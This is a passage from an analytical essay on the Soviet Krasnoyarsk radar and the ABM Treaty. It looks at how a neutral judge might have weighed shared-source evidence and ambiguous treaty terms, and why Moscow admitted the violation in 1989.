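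The last two rows show how Sidorov's list could have misled a judge. Six points, each worth 2 to 1 against the American case, would multiply to 64 to 1 and cancel that case entirely. But all six came from the accused government and described equipment that nobody else had examined, so together they should have counted as roughly one point. A debater can gain by splitting one weak point into six in this way. The judge should check where each clue came from before multiplying the odds, and debaters should have to disclose when two clues share a source.

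The difference between 98 and 83 per cent would also have affected what the judge could do. If a treaty required 90 per cent for a finding of violation, three clues from one source would not have been enough. But they would easily have justified an inspection, and an inspector with a compass could have provided some of the missing independent evidence.

### Where a disputed word stops the argument

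Checking could not have settled claim 2 while the parties disagreed about what "periphery" meant. Even if the debaters had measured the distance to Mongolia to the nearest metre, the judge would not have known whether 720 kilometres was too far. The Soviet definition might have been poor, but the treaty didn't contain a better one.

The dispute over "periphery" affected only one of the two grounds for finding a violation. Under the test suggested for vague terms, an accused state must show that its reading would change the verdict. The Soviet reading would not have changed it, because a radar that faced inward would have broken the rule even on the border. Katayev's note also relied on the antenna's direction, not its distance from the border. If the same radar had faced south, towards Mongolia, the verdict would have depended entirely on the meaning of "periphery", and the judge would probably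 have had to answer "undefined".

The word "for" was a greater danger to the American case, because claim 1 depended on it and the case could not succeed without claim 1. Soviet planners intended their early-warning radars to help track objects in space as well, so Krepon describes the cover story as "not entirely false". The most natural reading is that a radar that does both jobs is still "for" early warning, and that the exemption for space tracking lifts only the cap on power. Otherwise, either side could have made any early-warning radar legal by using it to follow a few satellites. But a judge would need an agreement between the governments on this reading, or at least a negotiating record that supports it.

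A Soviet debater might also have argued that building a radar is not "deploying" it. The treaty's limits on ABM systems explicitly cover components still under construction, but early-warning radars are not listed among those components. A judge that accepted this argument would have had to wait until the radar was working to find a violation, which would have defeated the rule's purpose of giving the other side years of notice. Debaters looking for borderline cases before the treaty took effect could have found all three of these gaps quickly.

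The Thule and Fylingdales charge would have needed a separate, short debate. Neither side disputed that phased arrays were replacing the old radars, so the judge would only have had to decide whether the right to keep an old radar included the right to replace it with a different kind. The judge would most likely have answered "undefined". The United States would have disliked that answer, and might have refused to accept a judge at all if its lawyers had foreseen it.

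### What an early verdict could have changed

A guilty verdict in 1984 would have given the Soviet government no new information. The planners had considered the treaty when they chose the site, and Ustinov, who had swayed the decision, was still defence minister. The Soviets had also just walked out of the main nuclear negotiations. They would most likely have rejected the verdict, perhaps complaining that the photographs were forged.

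A verdict would also have done little for Washington, which had already concluded that the radar was a violation. By 1987 the House of Representatives had voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, to support that finding. The administration's remaining problem was how to respond, and the following summer it still had no response that it wanted to make.

The verdict might have made a difference in three smaller ways. First, it might have saved the Soviets money, because in 1984 the radar was still years from completion and they had less to lose by stopping. By 1988 Shevardnadze was pleading with Shultz to save a big building full of costly equipment. An order to pause construction, which Ellis asked for at the start, would have been more useful than the verdict.

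An early finding could also have separated the proven charge from the doubtful one. If the judge had ruled that the radar was an illegal early-warning radar but answered "not shown" on battle management, American officials would have found it harder to use Krasnoyarsk as evidence that Moscow was about to deploy a nationwide defence. Some of them would have regarded that ruling as a defeat, even though it upheld their charge that the radar was illegal.

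The third effect is the most speculative. Katayev's note shows that some Soviet officials were willing to describe the violation accurately to each other. They might have used a finding from a judge their own government had accepted to argue against the defence ministry. The finding would have helped them more under Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, than under his predecessors.

The lack of a verdict also did less damage than one might expect after six years of denial. The Soviets never put the radar into operation, and they gave it up without receiving any of the concessions they had asked for. The main harms were delay and the suspicion the dispute raised about every other Soviet promise.

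### Why Moscow finally admitted it

Podvig and Woolf offer two explanations for the admission and don't choose between them. One is that the evidence, which the Americans could present openly, was strong enough to convince the Soviet Union to admit the violation. The other is that Gorbachev wanted nuclear disarmament and the radar was an obstacle to START. Krepon gives more weight to the treaty.

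The timing supports Krepon. The Americans knew the radar's position and direction in 1983, and the 1987 visit only confirmed them. Shevardnadze signed the paper on trading the radar away in 1987, defended the space centre with some emotion in 1988 and called the radar an open violation in 1989. Neither the radar nor the evidence about it changed much in those two years.

Soviet leaders had come to place more value on an agreement. In September 1987, according to Podvig, they stopped making cuts in nuclear weapons depend on a settlement about the ABM Treaty. Podvig (2013), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, found the same shift in Soviet archives on space weapons. An anti-satellite laser project that had been a top priority in 1985 had stopped by September 1987 because the leadership had come to see it as an obstacle to arms control. In August 1988, Washington announced that there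 would be no START agreement while the radar stood. Gorbachev badly wanted that agreement, and he gave way 13 months later.

Shevardnadze may also have wanted to deprive the Americans of an argument for building missile defences, as the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* argued that week. That motive fits his speech, in which he complained that the radar had undercut Moscow's own campaign to preserve the ABM Treaty. It explains the timing less well, because Moscow had had the same reason to admit the violation since 1983.

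Clear evidence still mattered because it made the American condition believable. Paul Warnke, Robert McNamara and other well-known supporters of arms control agreed with Reagan that the radar was illegal, so Moscow could not expect the Senate or a friendlier administration to let the matter drop. If the evidence had been secret, Gorbachev might have got his treaty without admitting anything. In the 9M729 dispute, the public lacked such evidence and the Russian government lacked Gorbachev's wish for a treaty, so comparing the two cases can't show which difference mattered more.
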